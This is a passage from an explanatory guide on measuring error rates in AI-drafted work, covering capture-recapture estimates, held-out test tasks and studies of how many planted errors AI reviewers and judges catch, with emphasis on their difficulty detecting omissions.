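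The formula assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to notice the obvious errors and miss the obscure ones. Suppose there are 10 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each would find about 10 errors, with about 8.2 in common. This large overlap makes both reviewers look thorough, so the formula would give an estimate of about 12 errors when there are actually 20.

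The estimate leaves out any kind of error that neither reviewer could find. The letters might contain another ten errors that can be found only by checking the accounts. If neither reviewer did so, their lists would not change, and the formula would still give 20.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on software inspections. It found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and warned that the estimates may be much too low. With only two reviewers, the result is best read as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on tone, because their lists will hardly overlap.

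### Testing the model on held-out tasks

Planted errors and second reviewers measure how well the officer catches mistakes. To find out whether the model has improved, the charity could give each new version the same set of tasks with known answers. These tasks must be held out, meaning that neither the model nor anyone adjusting its instructions has used them. The officer could collect past appeals whose accounts she has verified, have each version write the letters again, and count the wrong figures. That count would not depend on how attentive she is during everyday reviews.

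The set of letters has to be fairly large. If the number of faulty letters fell from four to two out of 20, chance could easily explain the drop. A fall from 40 to 20 out of 200 would be strong evidence of improvement.

Keeping tasks separate takes some care. Fox and colleagues set aside 151 pairs of notes before searching for better instructions for their AI judge. They divided the material by consultation, because notes on the same consultation share facts and a judge tuned on one could have an advantage on another. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used scientific papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they tested. Litvak published his test. He accepts that this will end its usefulness, but thinks others can easily make a new one from ten more papers.

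The known answers need checking too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written medical notes that researchers commonly use as the standard for AI notes. Every one differed from the recorded consultation in some important way. An LLM judge can't safely replace verified answers because it can miss real fixes.

A detection rate and a held-out error rate make the eight corrections in the first example easier to interpret. If the reviewer still catches 80% of planted errors and the model makes half as many errors on held-out tasks, the drafts have improved. If she catches 40% and the model makes as many errors as before, she is checking less. The drafts can also improve while she checks less, and then the number of corrections falls even further.

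### Can AI find what people miss?

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, so it could serve as a second reader. To test how many errors AI reviewers catch, Litvak planted 100 errors, including statistical mistakes, unjustified causal claims and missing information, in ten psychology papers and ran 11 systems on them between March and June 2026. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

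All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with details of whether they had registered their plans in advance. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because researchers can get a spurious result by running many analyses and reporting only the ones that work. Capture-recapture would also leave out these seven errors, because comparing the systems' lists could not reveal them.

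Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a reader would have to go through about 50 per paper to find the seven or so that identified planted errors, although some of the others may have pointed to real faults. He did not check all 100 errors by hand, and planted errors may differ from those in ordinary papers. Stronger models have appeared since, so the totals are probably out of date.

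In a similar test, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best system in astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and a different system did best in machine learning, catching 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. In astrophysics, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of the false citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. This suggests that AI reviewers check citations better when they read the sources.

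Using several different models helps more than asking one repeatedly. Litvak ran the same models three times and found no additional errors. But different models also share weaknesses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were only about as useful as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Pooling the errors that different models find can still help, because only one model has to catch an error, whereas a vote needs a majority. However, a person then has to deal with every model's false alarms.

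Adding more models does little to catch omissions if all of them are bad at finding them. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of medical notes, one intact and one with a planted error. Eight versions of a judge scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50 to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Physicians may not share this weakness, since in the simulation with patients' messages they missed omissions about as often as other errors.

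Fox and colleagues got better results by having the AI first list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each was in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, and listing the facts redoes part of it.

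Even this method provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues describe, physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes they rated. At that rate, about 57% of the notes flagged by the method would have an omission, so the flags would be worth reading. But a note that passed would still have a 13% chance of containing one.

For the donor letter, the officer could have an AI system list the facts in the charity's records that donors ought to know, then check the letter against each one. This could reveal that the letter omits the shelter's closure, if the closure is in the records and the system lists it. She should read the list herself before relying on the result.
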